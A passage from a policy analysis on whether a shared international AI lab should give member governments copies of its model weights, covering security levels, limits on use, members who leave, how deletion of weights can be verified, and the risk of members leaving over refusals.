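Security would probably decide this case. The copy would need protection against the most capable states, which is SL5 on RAND's scale, and Gekker and colleagues expected even AI labs to need at least five years to reach that level. If the ministry's site fell short, the members should refuse it the current model and offer substitutes. The ministry could use an older copy for its secret files and reserved computers at the lab for less sensitive work. An encrypted backup of the current model could also be stored in the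 ministry's country, and the ministry could open it together with the other key holders if the host cut off its access.

This would leave the ministry with a weaker model for its most secret work, and in a war it might be unable to reach the other key holders in time. The members would be accepting that risk on its behalf and should say so openly.

The members would also have to agree on what the ministry may do with any copy. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful purpose". In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Once a model is on a ministry's classified network, the other members could not enforce limits on its use by cutting off service and would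 have to rely on inspectors whom the ministry may not want to admit.

### A member asks for a copy on its way out

The hardest request may come from a member that is about to leave. It has paid for part of the model and wants to take a copy with it. Its site may be secure today, but once it leaves, it will have little reason to admit inspectors and no access to future versions that it could lose. It therefore fails the fifth and sixth steps.

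The lab could instead repay part of a departing member's contribution, as Iran eventually recovered most of its investment in EURODIF, or sell that member access for a fixed period. The agreement should also suspend every pending request from a member that gives notice to leave. Otherwise a government could request a copy, announce its departure a month later, and still receive the copy. A former member that was granted a copy earlier should have to keep admitting inspectors until the model is no more dangerous than those anyone can download.

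These rules give the host less reason to listen to the other members. Belfield expects allies in an American-led project to have little formal power beyond raising concerns and threatening to withdraw, and the threat to withdraw is weaker if a departing member loses everything. The members could soften the rules by letting a departing state keep an old model that would do little harm if it leaked.

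### Why nobody can fully verify deletion

If the departing member already had a copy, the lab would ask it to delete the weights. Inspectors can confirm that one particular drive no longer holds them by filling it with random data and then asking for all of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a two-terabyte drive that returns two terabytes of it has no room left for a model. Inspectors can also watch the member destroy the named chips and check each one against the registry.

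But the inspectors can test only the drives they know about, so they would miss a duplicate hidden months earlier or a model the holder had distilled from the copy. Binding the copy to named chips makes a duplicate less likely to be useful, but only if the holder never extracted the readable weights while the chips were in its building.

Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models have "no undo button". Releasing a licensed copy can be only partly undone. Legal terms offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models, although Meta's licence prohibited it. A joint lab would know its few holders by name, so it could punish a breach by keeping a deposit or withholding later versions, but only if someone discovered the breach. The members should therefore approve a copy only if they could tolerate the holder keeping it forever.

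An early approval also affects later requests. Once the lab has given one government a copy, refusing another suggests that it trusts the second government less. The first holder will also expect a replacement whenever its model becomes outdated. Before approving the first copy, the members should estimate the risk of theft as if every member able to meet the same conditions would receive one, because a risk that seems acceptable with one copy outside the lab may not seem acceptable with nine. They should also publish the conditions, so that later applicants have to meet them and cannot simply point to the first holder.

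### Would refusal drive members away?

A government that can't get a copy may build or buy its own model. The News International reported a week after the June order that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies. Belfield suggests that allies excluded from an American project might start a rival one, combining Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. If refusals led to several national models, each with weights that could be stolen, securing the lab's copy would have done little to make the members safer.

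This objection has some force, but few members could act on a threat to build their own models. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their European lab would cost €30 to €35 billion over its first three years, and most governments would join a shared lab because they could not pay that much alone. A weaker national model would also do less damage if someone stole it. Belfield calls the rival alliance a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

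Buying is more realistic because it costs little at the start. But a government that buys access to a foreign company's closed model still has no copy, faces the same risk of being cut off, and has no vote on how the supplier behaves. It could instead download an open model, which would be good enough for many ministries. The lab loses little by giving such members an old copy, so it should do so before they threaten to leave.

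Granting copies can weaken the partnership too. Until the current model becomes outdated, a member with a copy has less reason to keep paying for the lab. If several members stopped paying at once, the lab might be unable to train the next model.
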